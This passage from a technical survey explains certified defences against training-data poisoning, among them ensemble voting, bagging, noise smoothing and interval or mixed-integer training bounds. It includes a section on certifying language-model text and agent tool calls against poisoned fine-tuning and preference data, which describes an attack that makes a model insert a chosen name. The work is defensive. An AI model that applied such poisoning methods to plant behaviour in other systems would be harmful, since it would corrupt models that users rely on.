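On MNIST, 3,000 models trained on about 20 digits each are individually right only half the time, but their vote is right 93% of the time. Photographs are harder to learn from so few examples. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training set into 250 parts instead of 50 raises the highest possible radius from 25 to 125, but the median radius falls because the models agree less often.

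These were the first certificates for deep networks against arbitrary additions and removals. They are about half as large when counted in replacements, covering 254 overwritten images on MNIST and 4 of 50,000 on CIFAR-10. Levine and Feizi also offer a variant, SS-DPA, with larger radii against attackers who can change only labels.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested DPA with 3 to 16 parts on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. With 16 parts, the radius can't exceed 8 training points, or 0.0006% of the training data. The number of parts a dataset can support depends on how much data each model needs, which the Lethal Dose Conjecture (covered in a later section) makes precise.

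Wang and Feizi kept training time down by making each network narrower, dividing its width by the square root of the number of parts. Training all 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours on one graphics card, compared with 5.3 hours for a single wide network. However, prediction on 50,000 images took 78 seconds with the narrow networks and 14 seconds with the wide one.

### Letting each point reach several models

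DPA treats every part as if its model had voted for the winner. In the digit example, 25 models already vote for "7", and an attacker gains nothing by poisoning them. But an attacker could place a few changes so that they all fall in parts whose models vote for "1", and DPA's certificate has to cover that case.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reduces this loss by training several models on each point. The method hashes the data into $kd$ pieces and trains $kd$ models, each on $d$ pieces, with every piece going to $d$ models. Each model still trains on about $1/k$ of the data, and a changed point still affects $1/k$ of the models.

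The gain comes from counting the current votes of the $d$ affected models. Suppose $d = 16$ and the 16 models that use one piece cast 10 votes for "1", 4 for "7" and 2 for other digits. An attacker who controls this piece can reduce the lead of "1" over "7" by two for each vote for "1", by one for each vote for another digit and by nothing for each vote for "7", which is 22 in total. If all 16 had voted for "1", the reduction would be 32. To certify $r$ changes, Finite Aggregation adds up the $r$ largest reductions over all pieces and checks that "1" would still lead.

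The improvement has a limit. If 60% of all the models vote for "1" and 25% for "7", the loss per piece, averaged over all pieces and divided by $d$, is $1 + 0.60 - 0.25 = 1.35$ votes, compared with 2 in DPA. On a scale of 100 votes the lead is 35, so the radius is at most $35/1.35$, rounded down to 25, and at least DPA's 17. The more evenly the "1" votes are spread over the pieces, the closer the radius is to 25.

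With $d = 32$ and each model trained on one-fiftieth of the data, Wang and colleagues raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.4% to 50.3% at a symmetric distance of 10. Accuracy without an attack barely changed, but the method requires training 32 times as many models. They count additions and removals, as Levine and Feizi do, so a distance of 10 corresponds to 5 replacements.

They also measure how much certified accuracy understates a model's resistance when the attacker must use the same poisoned training set against every test image. They call the figure used here the "certified fraction" and reserve "certified accuracy" for a bound on accuracy under one attack. With plain DPA on CIFAR-10 and a single addition or removal, 67.9% of the test images are correctly classified and individually certified, but no single change can push accuracy below 68.8%.

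This second figure is hard to compute for larger budgets because the attacker can combine parts in many ways. Chen and colleagues turn the problem into an integer program that finds the largest number of predictions one attack could change.

### A second round of voting

In the digit example, the 15 models that voted for "4" or "9" do not affect the comparison between "1" and "7". *Run-Off Election* uses them by adding a second round of voting. The first round selects the two labels with the most votes. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

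Suppose that ten of the 15 models score "1" above "7" and the other five score "7" higher. The run-off then ends 70 to 30, and reversing it takes 21 changes. The attacker has two other routes, though, and the certificate has to cover the cheapest of the three:

- **Eliminating "1" in the first round.** Two labels would have to overtake it. A vote taken from "1" can go to only one of them, and in the example the attacker needs 30 changes.
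- **Bringing a different label into the run-off.** Eight changes are enough to move votes from "7" to "4" until "4" takes second place. But "4" must then beat "1". If 75 of the 100 models score "1" above "4", that takes 26 changes.

If no other label does better against "1", the radius is 20, up from 17. The second round can also lower the radius. If all 15 models preferred "7", the run-off would end 60 to 40 and the radius would be only 10.

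The theorem guarantees an unchanged prediction for symmetric distances strictly below its certificate, so a certificate of 21 in the paper is a radius of 20 in this report. The paper describes its budget $B$ as the number of points by which the dataset is "altered", which is easy to misread because one altered image counts as two units of $B$.

The table compares the methods' certified accuracies, in percent, at equal symmetric distances. The methods in the last three columns use 16 times as many models as DPA. The method in the final column trains 16 networks per part with different random seeds and averages their scores before the run-off.

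| Dataset and $k$ | Symmetric distance | Replacements | DPA | Finite Aggregation | Finite Aggregation with run-off | 16 networks per part with run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 400 | 200 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 65.3 | 69.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 10 | 5 | 46.4 | 48.9 | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 40 | 20 | 19.0 | 22.0 | 26.4 | 25.5 |
| GTSRB, 50 | 15 | 7 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 65.5 | 70.6 |

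A run-off among DPA's original models needs no extra training and adds as much as 4.7 percentage points on MNIST and about 3 on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10 with $k = 250$, this version took about 3 hours to train, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation with $d = 16$.

The paper's abstract also reports a gain of 27 points over the previous best. This gain comes from CIFAR-10 at a distance of 20, where certified accuracy is 47.6% with 32 networks per part but 27.5% with 16. That jump is out of line with the other results. On GTSRB, at the same distance and with $k = 50$, the same doubling adds less than half a point. The run-off itself adds at most 3.7 points over the same networks without it, so its typical benefit is a few points.

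### Certificates for generated text

A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so a certificate for the tenth token is no use if the attacker can change the third. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* addresses this by having the models in the ensemble vote on every token. Each model proposes the next token, the winning token is added to the text, and all the models continue from there.

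If each of the first ten tokens has a radius of at least $r$, then $r$ changes can't alter the first token. The vote on the second token therefore starts from the same text, so its result can't change either, and so on up to the tenth. The radius of the whole passage is at least the smallest of the ten radii. Voting on whole phrases is faster, but models that phrase the same answer differently split the vote.

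The paper calls this guarantee stability. It is often stricter than necessary, since an answer that begins "To clean" instead of "You should clean" does no harm. Validity is the weaker guarantee that an attacker can't force a particular harmful output. Suppose the votes for the next token are 60 for the leader, 25 for the runner-up and none for the harmful token, and each change to the training data moves one vote. An attacker can put the runner-up first with 18 changes, but needs 30 to tie the harmful token with the leader, so up to 29 changes can't force the harmful token.

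The largest experiment tests an agent that chooses among 150 external tools. It splits 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tunes a copy of a billion-parameter language model on each part. Every valid tool call other than the one the agent chose counts as a harmful output. The median radius is 249, close to the maximum of 250. The agent picks the right tool 67% of the time, so some of the calls with a large radius are wrong.

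The certificate covers 124 modified examples, or about 0.25% of the 50,000 in the dataset, which is half of the abstract's claim that attackers can "modify up to 0.5% of the dataset". The 0.5% figure matches the radius of 249, but the paper defines the radius as the size of the smallest successful attack, so the guarantee covers 248 changes. The paper also defines the threat model by symmetric distance, which counts each modified example as two changes.

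The larger figure could still be right for modifications, depending on how examples are assigned to parts. If an example's position in a fixed list decides its part, modifying the example affects only one vote, and the certificate covers 248 modifications. Parts of exactly 100 examples would fit this rule better than they would fit assignment by a hash of the content. But the certificate would then cover an addition or removal only if every other example stayed in its part.

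The certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models start from the same pretrained model, so poison in the pretraining data could affect every vote. The proof also requires each model's vote to depend only on its fine-tuning data and the text so far. Models that sample tokens, even at low temperature, meet this requirement only if the random seeds are fixed.

One prediction takes 150 seconds when a single graphics card runs the 500 models one after another, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers makes prediction about six times faster, but lowers the median radius to 163 and the accuracy to 54%.

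The guarantees are weaker for free-form answers. In a second experiment, 20 models learned from human preferences between pairs of answers. For the smallest of the three models tested, plain voting certified an average of 6.1 stable tokens against one change and 0.5 against nine. The validity guarantees lasted longer, averaging 20.8 tokens against one change and 9.2 against nine.

The same ensembles also resisted attacks much larger than their certificates cover. When attackers poisoned 10% of the preference data to make a model insert a chosen name into its answers, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model but at most 5.7% against the ensemble. Poison on that scale can reach all 20 parts, so this result is experimental, and no theorem guarantees it for other attacks.

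### Bagging: random samples in place of fixed parts

Bagging, the method of Jia and colleagues, trains each model on $k$ points drawn at random with replacement from the $n$ available. (Here $k$ is the sample size, not the number of parts.) The ensemble returns the label that a model trained on such a sample is most likely to predict.

Let $p_1$ be the probability of the leading label and $p_2$ that of the runner-up. The lead $p_1 - p_2$ needed to withstand $r$ changes depends on how many samples the attacker can affect.

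If an attacker replaces $r$ of the $n$ training points, a sample of $k$ independent draws avoids all the replaced points with probability $(1-r/n)^k$. These samples are equally likely before and after the attack, and models trained on them vote as before. In the worst case, the remaining share of votes, $1-(1-r/n)^k$, all moves from the leader to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by twice that share.

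If the attacker removes $r$ of the $n$ training points, the samples without any removed point again make up a share of $(1-r/n)^k$, and only these samples are still possible after the attack. In the worst case, the models trained on the lost samples had all voted for the leader, so the leader loses a vote share of $1-(1-r/n)^k$ and the runner-up gains nothing.

**Addition.** Adding $r$ points leaves all the old samples possible but reduces their share of the pool to $q = (1+r/n)^{-k}$. In the worst case, every model trained on a sample with a new point votes for the runner-up. The leader stays ahead if $q\,p_1 > q\,p_2 + (1-q)$, or equivalently if its lead $p_1 - p_2$ exceeds $1/q - 1$.

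The table shows the required lead, and the largest $r$ for $n = 60{,}000$, $k = 100$ and a lead of 0.5.

| Change | The lead must exceed | Largest $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | $2\bigl(1-(1-r/n)^k\bigr)$ | 172 |
| Addition | $(1+r/n)^k - 1$ | 243 |
| Removal | $1-(1-r/n)^k$ | 414 |

These conditions match the three corollaries that Jia and colleagues derive from their main theorem, apart from tiny rounding terms. The theorem covers every combination of changes that adds at most $r$ points and removes at most $r$. Its radius in the example is 172, the same as for replacement alone.

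This follows from an analysis in the paper's appendix, which shows that, for a given $r$, adding and removing equal numbers of points is the worst case as long as $r \le n\bigl(1-(1/2)^{1/(k-1)}\bigr)$. That bound is about 418 here, and even a unanimous vote withstands only 414 replacements, so the condition holds for every $r$ that can be certified. In the experiments, the curves for modifications and for all attacks coincide.

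Nobody can train a model on each of the $n^k$ possible samples, so Jia and colleagues train 1,000 models and estimate bounds on $p_1$ and $p_2$. They set the bounds so that the chance of even one wrong certificate among 10,000 test images is at most 0.1%. Even if all 1,000 models agree, the lead computed from these bounds is only about 0.96, which reduces the radius for replacements from 414 to about 390.

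Wang and colleagues object that an online service keeps receiving test inputs, so the chance of at least one wrong certificate grows over time. DPA, Finite Aggregation and the hash-based scheme of Chen and colleagues avoid this problem because they compute their votes exactly.

Jia and colleagues prove that nobody can certify more from the lead alone without assuming something about the learner. Finite Aggregation doesn't contradict this, because it also uses the votes of the models that saw a particular piece. As $d$ grows, Finite Aggregation approaches an ensemble in which each model sees each point with probability $1/k$, with $k$ as in DPA, which is very close to bagging.

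### Reading DPA and bagging side by side

On MNIST, bagging has a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 replaced images, compared with 86.5% for DPA with 1,200 parts. The two experiments used different networks and training, so the gap may not be due to the certification method alone. DPA measures its budget as a symmetric distance, which counts each replacement as one removal and one addition, so 100 replacements are a distance of 200. DPA's certified accuracy of 92.1% at a distance of 100 covers only 50 replacements.

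The same difference affects a comparison on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues write that DPA certifies over 46% of test images at 10 poisons, against less than 40% for bagging and a related random scheme. They mention that the random methods face a "somewhat more general" threat model, but argue that additions are the practical danger. Against 10 replacements, however, DPA certifies about 34%. Against additions alone, bagging can certify a larger radius than its general theorem gives, as the increase from 172 to 243 shows. The comparison is therefore biased against bagging under either threat model, although DPA may still be better against additions.

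### Past additions and future ones

A defender who fears that some of the observed points are planted needs the removal radius. For DPA, this is the same as the addition radius, because symmetric distance counts additions and removals alike. The digit prediction therefore withstands 17 additions, whether the attacker has already made them or makes them later.

For bagging, the number of added points a certificate covers depends heavily on whether the attacker adds them before or after the defender observes the training set. Suppose the defender observes 60,000 points, and the leading label gets 75% of the vote and the runner-up 25%. If an attacker planted up to 414 of those points, the label would have been the same without them. If the attacker has yet to add points to this set, the guarantee covers only 243 additions.

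The gap reflects more than slack in the proof. A learner could vote for the runner-up whenever its sample contains a new point. After 244 additions, about 66.64% of the samples contain only old points. The leader gets three quarters of these, or 49.98% of the vote, and loses. Planted points that are already in the data can't change the vote in this way, because the models have trained on them and the 75% and 25% vote shares already include their influence. Removing them only takes samples away.

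A defender who allows for up to 300 planted points in the training set can therefore certify that this prediction would be the same without them, but not that it would stay the same if 300 more were added.

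## Certificates against modified points

Bagging and Deep Partition Aggregation account for added or removed training points. If the attacker can only alter existing points, each point in the clean set corresponds to one in the observed set, which gives the certifier more information. The learner can trust all the features when only labels can change. If features can change only slightly, the defender can mask the change with random noise or calculate how much it could affect training.

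### Random label flips

The label-flipping defence of Rosenfeld and colleagues, described earlier, takes a vote over random flips of the training labels. To see how this limits an attacker, suppose the task has two classes. Let $q$ be the probability of flipping each label and $p$ the share of noisy training sets that lead to the winning label.

Suppose the attacker flips one label. Before the attack, the noisy version of that label equaled the original with probability $1-q$. Afterwards it does so with probability $q$. In the worst case, the winning votes include every noisy training set in which this label had its original value, and those sets have now become rarer. The winning label keeps its majority if

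$$p > 1 - q + \frac{q\,(1/2 - q)}{1-q}.$$

With $q = 0.3$, the winning label needs 78.6% of the vote to withstand one flip, and with $q = 0.4$ it needs 66.7%. By the same argument, the thresholds for ten flips are 99.4% and 89.3%. More noise therefore lowers the majority a certificate requires, but makes the labels harder to learn from.

To make up for the simplicity of their linear classifiers, Rosenfeld and colleagues first train a nonlinear feature extractor on the images without their labels. An attacker who can't alter the images can't affect this step. Even so, Levine and Feizi report that the method's accuracy on all ten handwritten digits was below 60% without any attack.

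### Using all the images and few of the labels

SS-DPA, the variant of Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) for label flips, makes fuller use of the trusted features. Levine and Feizi give each model only the labels from its own part of the data, but let it learn from all the images. Each model's training is therefore ordinary semi-supervised learning, with many examples and few labels. To save computation, they learn one set of features from the unlabeled images and share it among all the models.

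SS-DPA and DPA also assign points to parts differently. SS-DPA sorts the images by their pixel values and assigns them to parts 1 through $k$ in turn, starting again at part 1 after part $k$. DPA can't do this, because one inserted image would move every later image to another part. Flipping a label doesn't change the sorted order, so every image stays in its part and at most one vote changes.

The radius formula is the same as for DPA, except that each label flip counts as one change. The table compares the two methods. DPA's theorem counts a flip as two changes because the relabeled point could move to a different part. But the experiments hashed only the pixels, so a relabeled point stays in the same part under DPA too, and a DPA radius of r also holds for r label flips.

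| Dataset | Parts | One model's accuracy, DPA | One model's accuracy, SS-DPA | Vote's accuracy, DPA | Vote's accuracy, SS-DPA | Median radius in flips, DPA | Median radius in flips, SS-DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 57.7% | 93.4% | 93.9% | 509 | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 89.1% | 70.2% | 90.9% | 9 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 75.8% | 44.5% | 89.0% | none | 392 |
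| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 95.0% | 55.9% | 96.8% | 4 | 50 |

The unlabeled images help most on photographs. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, each model has about 50 labels and is still right three times out of four. The paper's medians of over 600 flips on MNIST and over 300 on CIFAR-10 were records when it appeared in 2021. The method of Rosenfeld and colleagues had reached fewer than 200 on MNIST and 175 on CIFAR-10.

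The radius is even larger on the task of telling 1s from 7s. A specialized form of SS-DPA classified 95.5% of the test images correctly, and each of those predictions withstood 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. Since $k$ models can't give a radius above $k/2$, this took at least 11,904 models, with barely more than one label each on average. That can work only if the images fall into two clear groups without labels, so that the labels are needed only to identify which group is the 1s.

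An SS-DPA certificate depends on the images being clean. All the models share features learned from every image, so a single altered image could affect all of their votes. A certificate of any radius therefore guarantees nothing against an attacker who can change one image.

### Exact answers for labels

Voting methods give up some robustness because they assume the worst about every affected model. Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) instead compute sound and complete certificates against label poisoning for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as a web of citations. They use the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how a very wide network trains. The kernel depends on the features and the architecture but not on the labels, so it stays fixed when the labels change. Sosnin and colleagues point out in their mixed-integer paper that this description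 is exact only in the limit of infinite width. For a network of ordinary size, the certificates are therefore exact only for an approximation of that network.

For linear classifiers, Gupta and colleagues define robustness as the smallest number of labels that someone must change so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and also gives $x$ a chosen label. This definition does not involve a training procedure. In one dataset of 1,404 handwritten 0s and 4s, changing two labels is enough for such a classifier to label a particular 0 as a 4.

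They bound this number from both sides:

- **Lower bound.** They divide the training set into parts, solve the problem exactly for each part and add up the results. The sum can't be too high, because each part may use its own classifier while the real problem has to use one for all.
- **Upper bound.** They add many copies of $x$ with the chosen label to the data, train a classifier and count the original points it gets wrong. Changing those labels is one way to reach the goal.

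The bounds can be far apart. On Census Income, with 80,136 training points, the upper bound averages 2,542 while the median lower bound is zero.

Neither bound is a certificate about a trained model, because most learners can return a model that makes some errors on its training data. Suppose no linear classifier fits the original labels with fewer than 500 errors. The robustness is then at least 500 for either label of $x$, including the label that the trained model already returns, which an attacker could get without modifying any training points.

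The experiments support the same conclusion. Gupta and colleagues compared their tool with an earlier attack that uses knowledge of the learner. On a dataset of short texts labeled by emotion, their lower bound averaged 560 label changes. The earlier attack's solutions averaged 232 changes on the inputs where it found one, and poisoning with them produced the desired label about 40% of the time. The two averages cover partly different inputs, so the comparison is only suggestive. Gupta and colleagues' definition is better suited to the other use they propose, contesting decisions.

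### One noise budget for the whole dataset

Small changes to features require a different kind of noise. RAB, the smoothing method by Weber and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to every training image and trains a model on the noisy data. It repeats this many times and takes a vote among the models. If an attacker moves the whole dataset by a distance $d$, the distribution of noisy datasets also shifts by $d$. A shift that is small compared with the noise can change only a few votes.

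In a two-class task with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a label with vote share $p$ keeps its majority as long as

$$d < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. For $p = 0.99$ it is 2.33.

Changing $m$ images by $\varepsilon$ each moves the whole dataset by $\varepsilon\sqrt{m}$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and 99% of the vote, the guarantee covers one changed image. Covering 100 would require a $\sigma$ of about 4.3, which would make the images unrecognizable if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

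RAB gains little from most images being clean. Every model trains on all the images, so the noise has to be large enough to hide all the changed ones at once.

### Noise on a small sample

BagFlip, by Zhang and colleagues (2022), avoids this by combining noise with bagging. Each model trains on a small random sample in which the defender has randomly changed some feature values and labels. The attacker's budget limits the number of poisoned points and the number of features that may differ in each. According to Rose and Oprea, the number of changed features is the only limit on features that BagFlip can use. A limit on the size of the change doesn't help, since a faint change to an image may alter every pixel.

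BagFlip also applies the same noise to features and labels, which requires as many possible feature values as there are classes. It therefore can't certify a ten-class task with black-and-white images against an attacker who changes both features and labels.

Rose and Oprea's framework lets the defender choose each kind of noise separately. It draws $k$ of the $n$ training points at random, adds noise to their features, flips some of their labels, adds noise to the test input and trains a model. The final prediction is a vote over many such runs.

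The proof compares the noisy samples before and after the attack. For every possible draw of $k$ positions, the framework pairs the sample from the original data with the sample from the altered data. Both have the same probability, because the attacker hasn't changed the number of points. The two samples differ only at the positions the attacker changed. If $s$ of the $k$ draws hit a changed point, the samples are at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{s}$ apart, and with Gaussian noise the share of votes that can differ between them is at most

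$$\delta(s) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{s}}{2\sigma}\right) - 1 .$$

The number $s$ follows a binomial distribution, since each draw hits one of the $m$ changed points with probability $m/n$. Averaging over it gives a limit on the total share of votes that the attacker can move:

$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{k} \binom{k}{s}\Bigl(\frac{m}{n}\Bigr)^{s}\Bigl(1-\frac{m}{n}\Bigr)^{k-s}\,\delta(s).$$

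The prediction is safe if the leading label is ahead by more than $2\tau$. This is the simplest version of the argument, and Rose and Oprea also use other measures of how far apart two distributions are, which can give larger radii for the same votes.

If the attacker may change a point without limit, $\delta(s)$ is 1 for every $s$ above zero, and the condition reduces to the one for bagging against replacements. The framework exactly reproduces both that earlier certificate and BagFlip's.

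### Why a region and not a radius

The formula shows why a single number describes such a prediction badly. Take 60,000 training images, samples of 100, noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ and a prediction with a lead of 0.6. The number of changed images it withstands depends on how much each may change:

| Largest change to each image ($\varepsilon$) | Changed images the prediction withstands |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 630 |
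| 1 | about 320 |
| 2 | about 220 |
| no limit | 213 |

All four rows are true of the same prediction. Reporting only "213" would hide its resistance to faint changes, and reporting only "630" would mislead anyone who expects an attacker to swap whole images. Rose and Oprea instead report a region, which also has dimensions for label changes and for changes to the test input. These dimensions interact. If the attacker can add a trigger to the test input, the votes change even for samples with no poisoned image, so the certificate can tolerate less poisoning.

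As $\varepsilon$ grew, the advantage of limiting it faded about as quickly in their experiments as in the table. On MNIST, the certificates for $\varepsilon = 1$ were substantially larger than those of plain bagging, but for $\varepsilon = 2$ they were nearly the same. Noise also lowered accuracy on clean data, where plain bagging was always the most accurate.

Sampling gave much stronger results than RAB. On handwritten 1s and 7s, with an attacker who also alters the test input, RAB could certify almost nothing once more than 0.5% of the training images might be poisoned. Rose and Oprea's method kept a certified accuracy above 45% at 2%, or about 260 images. A random sample of 100 images would contain only about two poisoned ones, so the noise has far fewer changes to mask.

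Noise on labels was less useful. It beat plain bagging only on the two-class tasks, where it extended the certificates on the 1s and 7s to 3.5% of the training set. A model can recognize a blurred image from the pixels that remain, but it has no information to correct a wrong label. All these results needed ensembles of 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

The proof would not work for an attacker who adds or removes points, because it pairs equally likely samples, and changing the number of points changes the probability of every draw. A separate argument covers that case for bagging, as the earlier formulas for addition and removal show, but Rose and Oprea do not combine it with noise.

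### Enclosing every model that training could reach

Noise and voting both change the learner. *Abstract Gradient Training* (AGT), by Sosnin and colleagues, keeps a single model and tracks how its training could go under every permitted change to the data.

A neural network computes its output using adjustable numbers called parameters. Gradient training starts from initial parameter values and processes the data in batches. For each point in a batch, it computes a gradient, which measures how the error on that point would respond to a small change in each parameter. It then averages the gradients and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

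The basic version of AGT replaces every number in this procedure with an interval:

1. Each parameter starts as an interval of zero width, since the initial values are known.
2. For each point in the batch, AGT computes the range of outputs that the network could give with any parameters in the current intervals. If the attacker can alter features, the features are intervals too.
3. It works backwards through the network to find the range of each point's gradient.
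4. It combines these ranges into a range for the average gradient, allowing for the changes the attacker may make to the batch.
5. It moves the parameter intervals accordingly and goes on to the next batch.

The final intervals contain every set of parameters that training could have produced. To certify a prediction, AGT runs the test input through the network with these intervals. If the lowest possible score of the predicted label is above the highest possible score of every other label, no permitted change to the data could have altered the prediction.

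The threat model matters mainly in the fourth step. Suppose a batch has five points whose gradients for one parameter are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with an average of 3. The attacker may interfere with one point.

| What the attacker may do | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Change a point so that its gradient moves by at most 0.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Remove a point | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Replace a point, with gradients clipped at 6 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

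Removing the 5 gives the lowest average under removal, and removing the 1 gives the highest. Under replacement, the new point could have a gradient of any size, so AGT has to clip all gradients to a fixed range, here from $-6$ to 6. The training procedure must use the same clipping, so the certificate applies to a model trained with clipping.

If the parameter starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, after one batch it lies between $-0.35$ and $-0.25$ under removal, and between $-0.4$ and $-0.08$ under replacement. In the next batch, even the gradients of untouched points become ranges, because they depend on a parameter known only to within an interval. The intervals tend to widen with every step.

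The paper's abstract lists adding new samples among the changes AGT covers, but its formal definition pairs each addition with a removal. The same reasoning could handle pure additions. In the example, one extra clipped gradient would put the average between 1.5 and 3.5. But a new point isn't assigned to any of the original batches, so the analysis would need a rule for assigning it.

### How tight the intervals are

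AGT is fast, typically adding less than twice the time of normal training, but its intervals contain many models that no attack could produce. It picks the worst points separately for each parameter, while a real attacker has to pick the same points for all of them. It also assumes the attacker can use the whole budget again in every batch. Larger batches and fewer passes through the data give better results, because each poisoned point then has less weight and the intervals have fewer steps to grow.

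The experiments use small networks or train only part of a larger one:

- **Electricity consumption.** A network with one hidden layer of 50 units predicts household power use, with batches of 10,000 records. AGT could still give a meaningful upper limit on the error when the attacker was allowed to alter all 10,000 slightly. Wider and deeper networks had weaker guarantees.
- **Retina scans.** A network with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units separates normal from abnormal scans. Sosnin and colleagues first trained it without one disease and then trained only its last layer on batches of 6,000 that included 3,000 scans of that disease. With up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, the certified accuracy stayed above the accuracy before this second stage. With small changes to features as well as labels, it fell faster.
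- **Steering.** A network with four convolutional layers predicts the steering angle of a car from camera images. Only its final layers, of 100, 50 and 10 units, trained on data with possible label errors. The guarantee depended strongly on how large each error could be.

In the last two experiments, the certificates cover only poison in the second stage of training. In the retina experiment, if the certified accuracy falls below the starting accuracy, the defender can no longer prove that the new data improved the model.

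A trigger on the test input was much harder to certify against. On the retina scans, changing each pixel by 0.009 at prediction time brought certified accuracy below 50% even without poisoning.

Sosnin and colleagues also compared AGT with the voting and smoothing defences on MNIST label flips, after reducing each image to 32 numbers. AGT beat the smoothing method of Rosenfeld and colleagues when there were few flips, but the voting defence, an ensemble of 3,000 models, did better than AGT at every budget. Sosnin and colleagues call this ensemble DPA, but the curve they reproduce is for SS-DPA. AGT took a few seconds. They report about 20 hours for the ensemble, while Levine and Feizi's training times imply about 8 hours, plus the time to learn the shared features.

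### An exact answer from one large problem

Part of the looseness comes from treating each parameter and each training step separately. In a small test with 10 parameters, 128 training points and an attacker who could flip one label, Sosnin and colleagues described all the steps together as one optimization problem. The plain intervals had a total width of 339.7 and took 2.2 seconds to compute. The joint problem reduced the width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes. Each of the narrower intervals was as tight as possible, because some label flip reached each end. The certificates were still slightly loose, because the intervals also allow combinations of parameter values that no single flip produces.

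The mixed-integer method, which Sosnin and colleagues published in February 2026, closes this last gap by putting the test inputs into the same problem. For each training point $i$ there is a variable $s_i$ that must be 0 or 1, and the altered features $\tilde x_i$ have to satisfy

$$x_i - \varepsilon s_i \;\le\; \tilde x_i \;\le\; x_i + \varepsilon s_i, \qquad \sum_i s_i \le r .$$

The point keeps its original features if $s_i = 0$, and each feature may move by up to $\varepsilon$ if $s_i = 1$. Further equations describe every gradient step and the final predictions, and a general-purpose solver searches for the attack that causes the most errors.

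Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and the solver also keeps a proven limit on how much damage any attack could do. When the damage from the best attack found equals that limit, the worst attack is known exactly. If time runs out first, the limit is still a sound certificate, and it is at least as tight as the one from the relaxations the method starts from.

All the experiments use a single linear layer, and the solver had one hour for each problem:

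| Dataset | Training points | Features | Attack studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 80 | 4 | replacing 8 points |
| Diabetes | 320 | 10 | changing 50 target values by up to 0.5 |
| Halfmoons | 100 | 9 | flipping labels |

On Halfmoons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, the solver proved its answer optimal for up to five label flips. There are about 79 million ways to flip at most five of 100 labels, so this is only a little beyond what could be settled by retraining on every possibility, which the solver's helper routine does for up to about four flips. The method is more useful when the changes are continuous, because they cannot be listed. On Diabetes, it showed that the most damaging changes to 50 target values make the training error oscillate instead of settling.

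The incomplete methods certified nothing in these experiments, because each training point has a large influence when there are so few. The mixed-integer method is therefore useful for very small problems, and it can show which attacks are the worst. It is still far from being able to certify the networks that AGT can handle.

Its figures give the accuracy under the worst single attack on the whole test set. This accuracy can be higher than the certified accuracy used so far.

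### Every point keeps its place

Both gradient methods assume the same starting parameters and the same data order before and after the attack, so a modified point takes the original's place in each batch that contained it.

The order of the training points alone can change a prediction. Suppose a model has one parameter that starts at 0, and each training point moves it halfway towards the point's label. With the labels 1, 1, 0, 0 it ends at 0.19, and with 0, 0, 1, 1 it ends at 0.75. If the model answers "yes" when the parameter is above 0.5, the two orders give opposite answers, so a certificate for one order may not hold for the other.

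Assuming a fixed starting point and order is less restrictive than it may seem for a model that a defender has already trained, because that model had only one of each. The certificate shows that the same run on modified training points would have given the same prediction. Sosnin and colleagues note that AGT could also cover varying orders, with more computation and looser results.

The assumption fails when a point's position depends on its contents. With Levine and Feizi's sorting step, for example, an attacker who alters an image can move it to a different place in the sorted list, which shifts every image between the old and new places by one. A pipeline that sorts by file size, or drops near-duplicates before forming batches, has the same problem.

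Removing a point from a list also shifts all the later ones. AGT's removal model avoids this by assuming that the deleted point leaves a gap, so its batch becomes smaller. A company that deletes a user's records and retrains would have to leave the same gaps for the certificate to apply.

The gaps matter less to a defender who suspects that some of the observed points were planted. A removal certificate from AGT shows that the prediction would have been the same if training had skipped those points, whichever they are. It does not show what the model would have predicted if the attacker had never planted them, because the clean points would then have formed different batches.

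## Whether the kind of change matters in learning theory and robust statistics

In the earlier bagging example, the same prediction withstood more removals than additions, and more additions than replacements. Some of that gap comes from how changes are counted, because a replacement is a removal and an addition at once. For example, the mean of 100 binary values, half of them ones, is 0.5. Removing ten zeros raises it to 50/90, or 0.556, adding ten ones raises it to 60/110, or 0.545, and changing ten zeros to ones raises it to 0.60. If each replacement counts as two changes, ten changes allow only five replacements, which raise the mean to 0.55, almost the same as ten removals or ten additions.

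That stops being true when the values are unbounded. An attacker can move the mean of 100 values from 0.5 to any number $M$ by adding the single value $101M - 50$. A removal only takes away an existing value, so its effect depends on how far the most extreme values lie from the rest.

The danger of additions also depends on the estimator. The numbers from 1 to 101 have a mean and a median of 51, and removing the ten smallest raises both to 56. Adding ten huge numbers also raises the median to 56, but it can raise the mean without limit. Changing the ten smallest numbers into huge ones raises the median to 61, twice as big a shift. For the median, the kinds of change differ only in how they are counted, since modifying a point is equivalent to removing one and adding another. Because the danger varies with the estimator, theorists often ask what the best possible learner could achieve against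 each kind of change.

### The standard models of corruption

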